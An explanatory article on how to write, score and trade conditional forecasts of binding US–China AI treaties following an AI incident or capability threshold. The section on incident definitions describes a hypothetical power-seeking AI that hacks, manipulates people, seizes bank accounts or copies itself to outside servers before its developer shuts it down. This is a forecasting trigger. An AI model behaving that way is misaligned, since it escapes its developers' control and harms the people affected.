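# Conditional forecasts of AI treaties: if a major AI incident or capability threshold occurs, will states sign binding limits?

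## What a conditional question about AI treaties asks

A conditional forecast of an AI treaty is an estimate of how likely states are to agree to binding limits on AI if a particular event happens, or if it does not. The event is usually a serious AI incident, such as an accident that kills many people, or a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that an AI system reaches for the first time. Binding limits are restrictions on developing or using AI that states accept as legal obligations, so dialogues, declarations and political understandings do not count.

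One example is "If an AI incident kills at least 100 people before the end of 2029, will the United States and China sign a treaty with binding limits on AI before the end of 2032?" The incident is the trigger, the treaty is the outcome, and the time allowed for the treaty is the window. The window here ends on a fixed date, but in other questions it is counted from the trigger, as in "within three years of the incident".

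The example is invented, but forecasting sites have questions with similar parts. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would reach the $1 billion threshold, and it excludes any incident that would have happened without the AI. A separate Manifold question, about an international moratorium on the most advanced systems, requires a restriction that is "binding or enforced, not merely advisory". A question listed in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* has a looser requirement. It covers any treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors AI development", so a treaty that only monitored AI, without limiting it, would count.

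Questions need this much detail because two people who agree about the future could otherwise give different answers. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that every conditional forecast must specify: the conditioning event, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places or people covered, and the causal role of the AI. Abaluck's example is a biological disaster after the release of a new model, but the list also applies to treaties. The places or people covered become the states that must sign, and the causal role becomes how much the AI must have contributed to the harm.

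### Why people ask

Interest in these questions comes from a common belief that governments will accept no binding limits until there is a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm them but not so severe that they can no longer respond. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore". The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* also reports Russell's account, and adds that the executive expected no government action before such a disaster. This second-hand account of one person's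 opinion is evidence that people near the top of the industry hold the view, but not that the view is right.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, takes the opposite side. It argues that public concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, that job losses could create the political will to stop AI without any catastrophe, and that politicians who understood the danger to their own lives would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. Its main precedent is nuclear weapons, because governments understood their destructive potential before the first detonation. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because governments that recognised the danger early still did not agree to disarm. The disarmament talks that the post mentions came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by the post's own account the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the goal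 but not on the details.

The two sides disagree about whether a treaty depends on a disaster. Readers cannot tell which side a forecaster is on from the overall probability they give for a treaty, because someone who thinks a treaty is impossible without a disaster, but that a disaster is fairly likely, can give the same probability as someone who thinks disasters make no difference.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

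Write I for the trigger and T for the outcome. The unconditional forecast, P(T), is the probability of the outcome with nothing supposed about the trigger. The conditional forecasts are P(T|I), the probability of the outcome if the trigger occurs, and P(T|not I), its probability if the trigger does not occur. The law of total probability connects them:

P(T) = P(I) × P(T|I) + P(not I) × P(T|not I)

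The first product in the formula is the probability that the trigger occurs and states agree to limits, and the second is the probability that they agree to limits without the trigger. Exactly one of these happens in any future with a treaty, so adding them gives the total probability of a treaty.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of the incident at 40%, the chance of a treaty after an incident at 20%, and the chance of a treaty without one at 5%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the incident happens in 40, and 8 of those contain a treaty. Of the other 60, 3 contain a treaty. A treaty therefore occurs in 11 of the 100 futures, so P(T) = 11%. The conditional gap, P(T|I) minus P(T|not I), is 15 percentage points.

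A reader who sees only the 11% cannot calculate that gap. For example, if the chance of a treaty is 11% both with and without the incident, the overall probability is also 11%, but the incident makes no difference. The table shows four opinions that all put the chance of the incident at 40% and give the same overall probability of a treaty.

| Opinion about the incident | P(T\|I) | P(T\|not I) | Conditional gap | P(T) |
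|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a treaty more likely | 20% | 5% | +15 points | 11% |
| It makes no difference | 11% | 11% | 0 | 11% |
| There is no treaty without it | 27.5% | 0% | +27.5 points | 11% |
| It makes a treaty less likely | 5% | 15% | −10 points | 11% |

The last row is a real possibility, since an alarming demonstration of what AI can do might push rival states to speed up their own programmes. Knowing P(T) and P(I) leaves one equation with two unknowns, but it does limit P(T|I). If the chance of an incident is 40% and the chance of a treaty is 11%, P(T|I) cannot exceed 27.5%, because 40% of anything larger would be more than 11%. The limit loosens as the incident becomes less likely. If the incident has only a 10% chance, a treaty probability of 11% is compatible with any value of P(T|I) from 0 to 100%. Unconditional forecasts are therefore least informative about the rare,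 severe incidents that people usually mean by "warning shots".

The notation also separates the claim that states won't agree to a treaty without a crisis from the claim that a crisis would probably produce one, which are easy to confuse. The first claim means that P(T|not I) is close to zero, but P(T|I) could still be high or low. Someone who thinks a crisis is necessary for a treaty but would seldom produce one would give a low number for both probabilities, with a small gap between them.

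Metaculus, a forecasting website, designed conditional pairs to address this problem. Each pair asks for the probability of an outcome (the "child" question) if a trigger event (the "parent" question) happens and if it does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) points out that two forecasters can agree on the probability of each of two events but disagree sharply about how the events are related. In the site's launch example, users put the chance that the market value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. Another Metaculus pair asked about an AI treaty between the United States and China, but its trigger was a ban or forced sale of TikTok in the United States, which was unrelated to any AI incident.

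Asking for all the numbers also catches mistakes. In *Conditional series*, the research organisation Ought gave internal consistency as one of its reasons for writing a set of paired questions for Metaculus. The law of total probability makes P(T) a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them. A forecaster who answers 20% with an incident, 5% without one and 30% overall has made an error, whatever the true chance of an incident.

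### Where the forecasts come from

Published forecasts of AI treaties come from a few kinds of sources, which differ in what forecasters have to do and what they could lose by being wrong.

Metaculus users state probabilities directly, from 0.1% to 99.9%. The site combines these forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and it scores each user once the answer is known. According to the Metaculus guide for forecasters, users get the best results by entering the probability they actually believe.

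Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money, called mana, to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, users cannot convert mana into cash, anyone can write a question, and the person who wrote it normally decides how it settles. Because anyone can write one, Manifold has many questions on unusual subjects, including AI moratoriums, but the quality of each question's wording and final ruling depends heavily on one volunteer.

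Polymarket and Kalshi run real-money prediction markets, so their traders have a stronger motive to be right. They also have a reason to avoid questions that would tie up their money for years.

Expert panels and workshops collect judgements from small groups. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and drew from them 75 questions whose answers would change their minds about the danger from AI. In the AI Pathways workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, described four possible states of the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. They asked specialists which developments would lead to each, and professional forecasters then supplied probabilities. Such groups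 can consider subjects that no market would and can record reasons along with numbers, but their judgements depend on whom the organisers invite.

### Reading a price as a probability

Readers infer a probability from a prediction market's price. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* explains that a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If a trader believes the event has probability q, they expect the contract to pay q dollars on average, so buying it for p dollars gives an expected profit of q − p. Traders therefore have a reason to buy when q is above p and to sell when it is below. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance, and people then read a price of 11 cents as a probability of about 11%.

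The probability Polymarket displays may not be a price at which anyone can trade. The site shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so if these are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%. When the gap is more than 10 cents, it instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old if the market is quiet.

Even an exact price may not equal traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. In a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski, traders care only about expected profit and put all their money on the side they prefer. A price of p is then compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a contract at 11 cents, that means anywhere from about 1% to about 21%. In later models, where traders are more cautious and their beliefs are spread evenly around the middle, the price does match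 the average belief. So the usual reading of a price depends on assumptions about how people bet.

Bürgi and colleagues examined more than 300,000 prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025 and found that events with higher prices did happen more often, but that cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied. People who bought at less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Leaving fees aside, a loss of that size implies that a contract at 5 cents pays out about 2 times in 100. Since contracts on events like a treaty with binding limits are usually cheap, the price of such a contract is more likely to overstate the chance than to understate it. However, the Kalshi prices all came from the last ten days before a market closed, and a contract on a treaty may run for years, so the size of the error could be quite different.

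### What makes an answer useful

A conditional question about AI treaties should have a trigger and an outcome clear enough for people to agree afterwards on whether each occurred. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), investigators could in principle count the deaths that define the trigger, but the outcome is whether the policy response will be "insufficient", and reasonable people could disagree about that even if they knew all the facts.

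The answer should also be checkable within a useful time, but that question does not settle until July 2050. A conditional forecast of what follows an incident can be scored only if the incident happens. Otherwise, Metaculus annuls the question, canceling it without a score.

Finally, readers need a reason to treat the conditional gap as evidence about the effect of a crisis. P(T|I) is the probability of a treaty in futures where an incident happens, and those futures tend to differ from others in more than the incident. If fierce competition between the United States and China makes accidents more likely and treaties less likely, forecasters could report a gap of zero while believing that an accident by itself would push both governments towards an agreement. Abaluck makes the same distinction between conditional forecasts and counterfactual ones, which estimate what a particular change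 would cause, and considers the latter more relevant to decisions.

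## Defining the incident, the capability threshold and the binding limit

Existing conditional questions define incidents, capability thresholds and treaties so differently that the same events would resolve some of them as yes and others as no.

### Incidents

Manifold's question about AI incidents measures harm by adding deaths and damage together. A crash that killed 60 people and destroyed $400 million of property would just reach its $1 billion threshold. The creator's examples include the crash of an aircraft flown by an AI, the collapse of a building designed by an AI, and a military strike that the operators of an AI-led weapon did not intend.

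Harm that builds up over many events does not count, however large the total. Ordinary software bugs, failures of simple systems such as speech recognition, and most falls in share prices also do not count. Near misses are excluded too. If engineers stopped an AI agent a minute before it launched a missile, the harm would be zero, although the scare might influence governments more than a plane crash would.

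Deciding whether AI was the cause is harder. In February 2025 the market's creator added that an event counts if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the AI only acted as a research assistant. An attack by terrorists who learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen would therefore probably not count, even if they could not have made it otherwise. The creator decides such cases alone and has promised not to bet on the market.

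In their study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues wrote several questions with the same type of threshold. Most have further conditions, but their definitions of harm compare with Manifold's as follows.

| Event | Deaths | Damage | Test of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's incident | 100 | $1 billion, deaths included | The creator judges that AI was the direct cause |
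| Largest AI accident | 100 | Over $1 billion within a year | Later analyses cannot blame human error or malice entirely |
| Repeated warning shots | 200 | $2 billion | None beyond "AI system(s) cause" the event |
| Repeated harm by large companies | 1,000 | $10 billion | Experts conclude that it would not have happened without the company's AI |
| Accidental damage by 2040 | 1,000 | 0.001% of world output | The designers or deployers did not intend it |
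| Mass deaths | Over 1 million | None | Experts find that no human in control intended the deaths |

The first four rows equate one death with $10 million of damage. Only Manifold adds deaths and damage together, so the crash with 60 deaths and $400 million of damage would meet only Manifold's threshold. The two questions about repeated harm would make poor triggers for a treaty question, because states might respond to the first disaster before a second one met the condition. One question requires the second disaster to come at least two years after the first, and the other requires it within five years.

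Metaculus's 2023 AI Pathways workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" by how politicians react to it. The term covers any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that leads a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as a head of state or cabinet member, to express concern in public. This bar is so low that participants put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 80%. The workshop defined a "global catastrophe" as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Almost everything people call a warning shot falls between these two definitions.

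A trigger based on an official's public statement is easy to check, and it captures the political alarm that is supposed to lead to a treaty. But such a statement is already a small political response, so the trigger partly selects for governments that are willing to act. It also misses failures that governments keep secret, such as those in classified military systems. The workshop's definition has no test of whether AI caused the disaster and names nobody to apply such a test.

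The Forecasting Research Institute's question about "administrative disempowerment" covers harm without deaths. It settles as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in one country do any of the following:

- keep at least 1% of the population from their money, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of national output, for a year
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy
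- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- cut more than 10% of the population off from all or part of the internet for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

In a large country these thresholds are high. McCaslin and colleagues note that 81,000 people were on the American No Fly List in 2016, whereas 3% of US residents would have been nearly 10 million. In Iceland, freezing the savings of about 4,000 people would be enough. It is also unclear when AI counts as "responsible". If a government deliberately used AI to keep a minority from travelling, some judges would blame the AI and others the government, and the question has no rule for who decides.

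The institute's question about power-seeking can resolve as yes without any harm. It does so if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system has done something on a list that includes hacking, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people and copying itself. The $5 million threshold is low, since one estimate put the cost of training the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017 at $35 million. The definition would include many near misses that Manifold's leaves out, but not a dangerous system that its developer kept running. The developer is also usually the only one who sees both the behaviour and the shutdown.

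Suppose an AI agent copies itself to outside servers, its developer shuts it down, and nobody is hurt. The power-seeking question would resolve yes and Manifold's would resolve no. If an AI crashed an airliner with 150 people on board, the answers would be reversed. The workshop's definition might cover both events or neither, depending on what a minister said about them afterwards.

### Capability thresholds

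An AI system can reach a capability threshold without causing an accident, but someone still has to determine when it has. To do this, question writers have relied on benchmark scores, experts and the developers themselves.

Benchmark thresholds are the easiest to check. One of the questions from McCaslin and colleagues requires a single system to average 95% on a well-known set of exam questions, explore the whole first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, and earn $100 million. But such tests go out of date. A developer has little reason to run a current model on a video game from 1984, so the threshold could go unmet because nobody tried. Scores can also mislead if the questions were in a model's training data. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, raises this problem about GPT-4.

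Experts can judge concepts that no test measures. Another of the institute's questions, on whether "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI exists, resolves as yes if Joe Carlsmith, who wrote that definition, is at least 90% confident that it does. Forecasters therefore have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology. A panel takes over if Carlsmith is unavailable.

Developers know most about their own systems, and some have published thresholds that they promise to watch for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, has one for AI-automated research. Anthropic considers it met if the company determines that either of two things is true. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration"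 of AI progress, which has several parts:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- The normal rate is whichever is faster: the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

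Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the combined factor would be about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in the filing that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because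 the filing concerns the company's progress as a whole.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had studied the same acceleration with access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The range for the speed-up was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which includes the threshold of 2.

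Would a trigger about automated research have occurred by November 10? The answer depends on the wording.

| Trigger | Had it occurred? |
|---|---|
| A leading developer declares that it has met its own threshold for automated research | Yes |
| A developer declares that a model it has released meets the threshold | No, on Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 |
| An outside evaluator's best estimate is that progress has doubled | Arguably, since METR's estimate was about 2 |
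| An outside evaluator is confident that progress has at least doubled | No, since METR's range began at about 1.3 |
| AI can replace a developer's whole research staff at competitive cost | No, on Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 |

People who agreed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold could still disagree about when. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*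 (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A developer's declaration is easy to verify, but the developer controls both the declaration and the threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An earlier version set a much lower threshold, which included the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. In April, Anthropic reworded the threshold because readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. A forecast question that uses such a threshold as a trigger should therefore quote its text, so that later revisions do not change the question.

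They should also say where the declaration may appear. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a judge who checked only those places would have missed the declaration. A sentence in a securities filing is also a weak test of the theory that new capabilities frighten governments into an agreement.

### Binding limits

Agreement between states usually develops in steps, and a question has to say which step counts.

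1. Dialogue: officials meet and exchange views without promising anything.
2. Political declaration: governments publish a joint statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety of 2023, which the United States and China both endorsed. It creates no legal obligations.
3. Signature: governments sign a treaty. They should not undermine its purpose from then on, but its limits usually do not bind them yet.
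4. Ratification: each state formally consents to be bound. In the United States this normally requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate.
5. Entry into force: the treaty becomes binding on the states that have joined, once enough of them, or particular ones, have ratified it.
6. Compliance: states keep within the limits.

The answer to a forecast question can differ for decades depending on whether the question is about signature or entry into force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they do. A question about signature would have resolved as yes that year, while one about entry into force would still be a no 30 years later. States can also agree to follow a treaty's limits without bringing it into force. The United States and the Soviet Union both undertook to observe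 the limits on nuclear weapons in SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but which never entered into force.

Metaculus' long-running question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, would require more than signature, because in treaty law a "party" is a state for which a treaty is in force. But its requirements for the treaty's content are loose. The phrase "controls or monitors" would cover an agreement between the two countries merely to notify each other of large training runs.

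The 2023 workshop asked about a looser step on a more specific subject. It considered whether the United States and China would sign a treaty requiring "mutual transparency over large training runs", which would still not be a binding limit on AI. One of the workshop's scenarios does include a limit, with the United States leading the world towards a ban on training runs of more than about 10²⁸ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the ban would cap the total calculation used to train a model. Even a cap may have no effect if it is far above anything developers plan to do.

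The final wording of a treaty question can easily omit what the question was meant to test, as one of the institute's questions shows. One expert suggested a scenario in which a major AI disaster leads to very strong coordination between the United States, China and other countries, but the finished question leaves out the disaster. It is about whether, by 2050, there will be an intergovernmental organisation that promotes and verifies adherence to AI standards, has a budget of at least $20 million, includes the United States and China as members, and has leaders who understand the most extreme risks from AI. Such an organisation could exist without any disaster, and its standards need not be legally binding.

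A question must also name the states that have to join. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it in September 2024. It does not cap training, and China was not among the signatories. If a question asked only whether several major powers would sign "a binding AI treaty", the convention might count. Requiring both the United States and China would exclude it, and those are the countries where the leading developers mainly work. However, a treaty among 50 other states would not count either.

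### The window

If the forecast window ends on a fixed date, a late trigger leaves little time for the outcome. The problem is worst when the trigger and the outcome share a deadline. For example, one of the workshop's questions was whether the United States would restrict computing power by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe occurred before then. A catastrophe in the last month would have left the government at most a month to adopt restrictions.

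Suppose that after an incident states have a 10% chance of signing a treaty in each year that passes without one. If the window runs for three years from the incident, the chance of a treaty is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the incident and the treaty must instead both happen within a fixed three-year period, an incident at the start still leaves a 27% chance, but one after two years leaves only 10%. The average is about 14% if the incident is equally likely to happen at any time in the period. A forecaster with the same belief about how states behave would therefore give about half the probability with the fixed period. The real effect could be larger, because a treaty is less likely in the first months, before negotiators have had time to write one.

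Counting from the trigger solves this problem, but if there is no incident, there is no date to count from, so the "no incident" half of a conditional pair has no window. The trigger's date may also be disputed, as with Anthropic's threshold, where July and November are both defensible.

One compromise is to set two fixed dates, with the deadline for the treaty several years after the deadline for the incident. The forecasts with and without an incident then end on the same day, and even a late incident leaves time to negotiate. But if the incident must happen by 2029 and the treaty by 2032, a disaster in 2030 that leads to a treaty in 2031 counts as a treaty without an incident. A longer gap gives diplomats more time but allows more of these cases.

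### Resolution councils

Some terms remain vague even when carefully defined. For these cases, *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council", a group that uses its own judgement to settle questions that no other source can answer. The paper's examples include the size of the largest training run and the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models, which China is unlikely to disclose. Forecasters predict the council's best estimate, so the council can settle a question even if the exact figure never becomes public.

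For a treaty question, a council could decide whether an accident would have happened without AI, or whether a treaty clause really limits anything. It would be less useful for judging how much an incident had reduced the risk of extinction. On a similar question, according to the same list, the council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. Somebody also has to recruit and perhaps pay members who will still be available years later, and forecasters have to guess how those members will vote. Giving the council a narrow task and making its members and voting rules public from the start reduces the guesswork.

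### A model question

A full version of a question about a deadly incident and a treaty between the United States and China could read:

> Suppose that a single event causes at least 100 deaths, not counting deaths that a state's armed forces intended, and that it would not have happened without the actions or output of a general-purpose AI system. Suppose also that the hundredth death occurs between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029, and before the United States and China have both signed a treaty of the kind described here. By December 31, 2032, will both countries have signed a treaty that, once in force, legally obliges them to keep the training of AI systems below a stated amount of computing power, or not to train or deploy a defined class of general-purpose AI systems? "Treaty" means any written agreement that binds states under international law, whatever its title. An agreement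 that requires only reporting, monitoring, testing or consultation does not count. A council of five, whose members the platform names before the question opens, decides by majority vote whether the event and the treaty meet these descriptions. It rules within six months of each and publishes its reasons. If no such event occurs, the platform annuls this question and settles a paired question that supposes there was no such event.

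The trigger uses deaths because investigators can usually count them sooner than they can agree on economic damage. This leaves out a cyberattack that costs billions but kills nobody, which would need its own question. The hundredth death gives the event a clear date even if it unfolds slowly, as an epidemic would.

The incident must come before the treaty, because a treaty signed in 2028 cannot be a response to a disaster in 2029. Putting this condition in the trigger rather than the outcome counts such cases under "no incident". The outcome is then the same in both conditional forecasts, so the law of total probability still applies to them.

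AI counts as a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. An attack by terrorists who could not have made their weapon without a chatbot's help would therefore count, although it would not under Manifold's rule. Without the exception for armed forces, any war in which an army used AI to choose targets could count as the trigger.

The outcome to forecast is signature, because it has a public date and can plausibly happen within three years of even the latest incident. Signature shows that two governments have agreed on limits, but not that the limits bind them yet, so a separate question with a later deadline should cover entry into force. The definition of a treaty is broad because American law uses the word only for agreements that go through the Senate's two-thirds vote. That narrower meaning would exclude the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles, which was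 legally binding but which the United States joined through ordinary votes in both houses of Congress.

Only a cap on computing power or a ban on a class of systems counts as a limit. This excludes the transparency agreements that the phrase "controls or monitors" would include. It also excludes a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, which would be a binding limit on how AI is used but wouldn't restrict what developers build. The council has to decide whether a cap too high to restrict anyone counts as a limit, and it should publish its decision before trading or forecasting begins.

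## How conditional forecasts are collected, traded and settled

Forecasting sites, markets and research groups use several methods to collect conditional forecasts and reward good ones. The methods differ most in what happens to a forecast if the incident never occurs. To compare them, suppose again that an incident has a 40% chance, and that the chance of a treaty is 20% after an incident and 5% without one.

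### Scored conditional pairs

To create a conditional pair on Metaculus, a user picks two existing questions, one for the trigger and one for the outcome. The site settles the pair automatically once it has settled both questions.

One example is the Metaculus pair that links a TikTok ban or forced sale to an AI treaty between the United States and China. Its trigger comes from the question *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*, which had 107 forecasters and a deadline at the end of 2024. Only 11 people forecast the pair itself, and Metaculus shows their combined probability of a treaty as 1% if the ban or sale happened and 5% if it did not. The pair was part of the *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month Metaculus tournament with a new conditional question each week.

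The TikTok question resolved as yes, so the site annulled the "if no" branch, which stood at 5%. The two countries did not agree on a treaty, so the "if yes" branch resolved as no, and the site scored it. The trigger was not an AI incident, so the result is not evidence about whether a crisis leads to a treaty. The difference between 1% and 5% is also hard to interpret, because the two numbers may come from different dates. Forecasters cannot update a branch after the site annuls it, but the "if yes" forecast could keep falling as the deadline approached.

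Metaculus scores the surviving branch like an ordinary yes-or-no question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all its scores derive from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability p that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The site's Baseline score rescales the log score so that an answer of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100:

log score = ln(p)

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

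Someone who put the chance of a treaty at 1%, and so the chance of no treaty at 99%, scored about +99 because no treaty was signed. If the countries had signed one, the same forecast would have scored −564. A forecast of 5% on this branch would have scored about +93, so the result did little to separate a 1% forecast from one five times higher.

The log score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Simpler rules can reward exaggeration instead. Suppose a site paid people the probability they gave to the right answer, and asked whether a die would land on six. A forecaster who gave the true chance of 17% would average 0.72, but one who gave 5% would average 0.80.

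With the log score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports r expects to score

q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r). It is zero only when r equals q, so an honest report gives the highest expected score.

Annulment does not change that. The "if yes" branch is scored only if the trigger occurs, so its expected score is the expression above multiplied by P(I), which peaks at the same forecast. But annulment reduces the expected loss from a careless answer. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% but enters 10% loses about 6.4 Baseline points on average. If the question counts only after an incident that has a 40% chance of occurring, the average loss falls to 2.6 points, and with a 5% chance it falls to 0.3.

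Prizes add little to this incentive. Under the tournament rules that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, rankings depend on the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If no treaty is signed, a forecaster who gave 1% scores only about 4 points higher than one who gave 5%.

The site also averages each score over the time a question was due to stay open, counting zero for any time after an early resolution. If a treaty came one year into a five-year question, a forecaster who had expected it would keep only a fifth of the score. Without this rule, people could raise their scores by starting with high forecasts and lowering them later, because a question of this kind can resolve early only as yes.

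In another pair of questions, Metaculus forecasters predicted when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing power before 2026. The site shows answers from 12 forecasters of July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them. The government did not impose restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast, which can never be checked.

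### Called-off markets

A prediction market can handle a condition by cancelling every bet if the trigger does not occur. A trader who pays 20 cents for a "yes" share in "treaty if there is an incident" gets the 20 cents back if there is no incident, loses it if there is an incident but no treaty, and collects the payout if there are both.

| What happens | The trader receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
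| An incident, then a treaty | $1 | +80 cents |
| An incident, but no treaty | Nothing | −20 cents |
| No incident | The 20 cents back | 0 |

If the trader believes that a treaty has probability q after an incident, the expected profit is

P(I) × [q × 0.80 − (1 − q) × 0.20] = P(I) × (q − 0.20)

This is positive whenever q is above 20%, whatever the chance of an incident. Traders can therefore agree on the price even if they disagree completely about how dangerous AI is, which is the method's main advantage. If the incident happens, the market continues as an ordinary market on a treaty.

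The refund causes a problem for anyone who wants to sell early. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at 20 cents for $20. The price rises to 35 cents after a summit goes well, and the trader sells the shares for $35 and withdraws the money. If there is no incident by the deadline, the site has to reverse both trades. The first trader must return the $35, which goes to the second buyer, and gets back the original $20, so the trader has to repay the $15 profit. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on Manifold's site, works through a similar case and concludes that a platform cannot let traders withdraw such profits, or bet them elsewhere, until it knows whether the condition holds. This makes trading costly when the deadline is years away, because profits could be locked up until then.

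Manifold reverses trades when a market resolves as "N/A" (not applicable). *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* warns that traders who correctly predicted a price movement lose the profits they had already taken. One proposed remedy would make "N/A" a third outcome with its own shares. Every bet would include some of these shares, which would pay out if the condition failed, so the site would not need to reverse any trades. Manifold traders at one point put the chance that the site would adopt the idea by the end of 2025 at 5%.

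Refunds also make it cheaper to distort a price. A campaign group that wanted a treaty to look likely after an incident could keep bidding the price up and get its money back if no incident occurred. One reader of the *Futarchy* post similarly argued that people who distort prices run a greater risk when a market does not refund their bets.

### Joint contracts

A market can avoid refunds by selling shares in combinations of events. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes four linked shares, each of which pays $1 for one combination of condition and outcome. With the example's probabilities, they would have these prices:

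| | Treaty | No treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | 8 cents | 32 cents | 40 cents |
| **No incident** | 3 cents | 57 cents | 60 cents |

Exactly one of the four pays out, so together they cost $1. The conditional probability is the price of "incident and treaty" divided by the price of "incident":

P(T|I) = P(I and T) / P(I) = 8 / 40 = 20%

The other row gives 3/60, or 5%, and the treaty column adds up to 11%, the unconditional forecast. A single market therefore provides all the numbers needed to calculate the conditional gap.

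Traders can still make the same bet as in a called-off market. For $20, they can buy 100 shares in "incident and treaty" for $8 and 20 shares in "no incident" for $12. The shares pay $100 if there is an incident and a treaty, nothing if there is an incident without a treaty, and $20 if there is no incident, as 100 called-off shares would.

The difference appears when a trader sells early. Suppose again that the chance of a treaty after an incident rises to 35%, so that "incident and treaty" costs 14 cents. The trader can sell everything for $14 plus $12, or $26, and keep the $6 profit whatever happens next. The called-off shares would have made a $15 profit, but only if an incident occurred. With a 40% chance of an incident, that profit also averages $6.

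However, dividing one price by another magnifies errors. If "incident and treaty" trades at 8 cents and "incident" at 40 cents, the ratio is 20%, and a one-cent error in the first price moves it to 17.5% or 22.5%. If an incident is much less likely and the prices are 1 cent and 5 cents, the ratio is still 20%, but the same error moves it to 0% or 40%. An error in the joint price is multiplied by 1/P(I), which is 2.5 for the likelier incident and 20 for the rarer one. If the market quotes only whole cents, a joint price of 1 cent could mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5 cents, so rounding that price would by itself leave a range from 10% to 30%.

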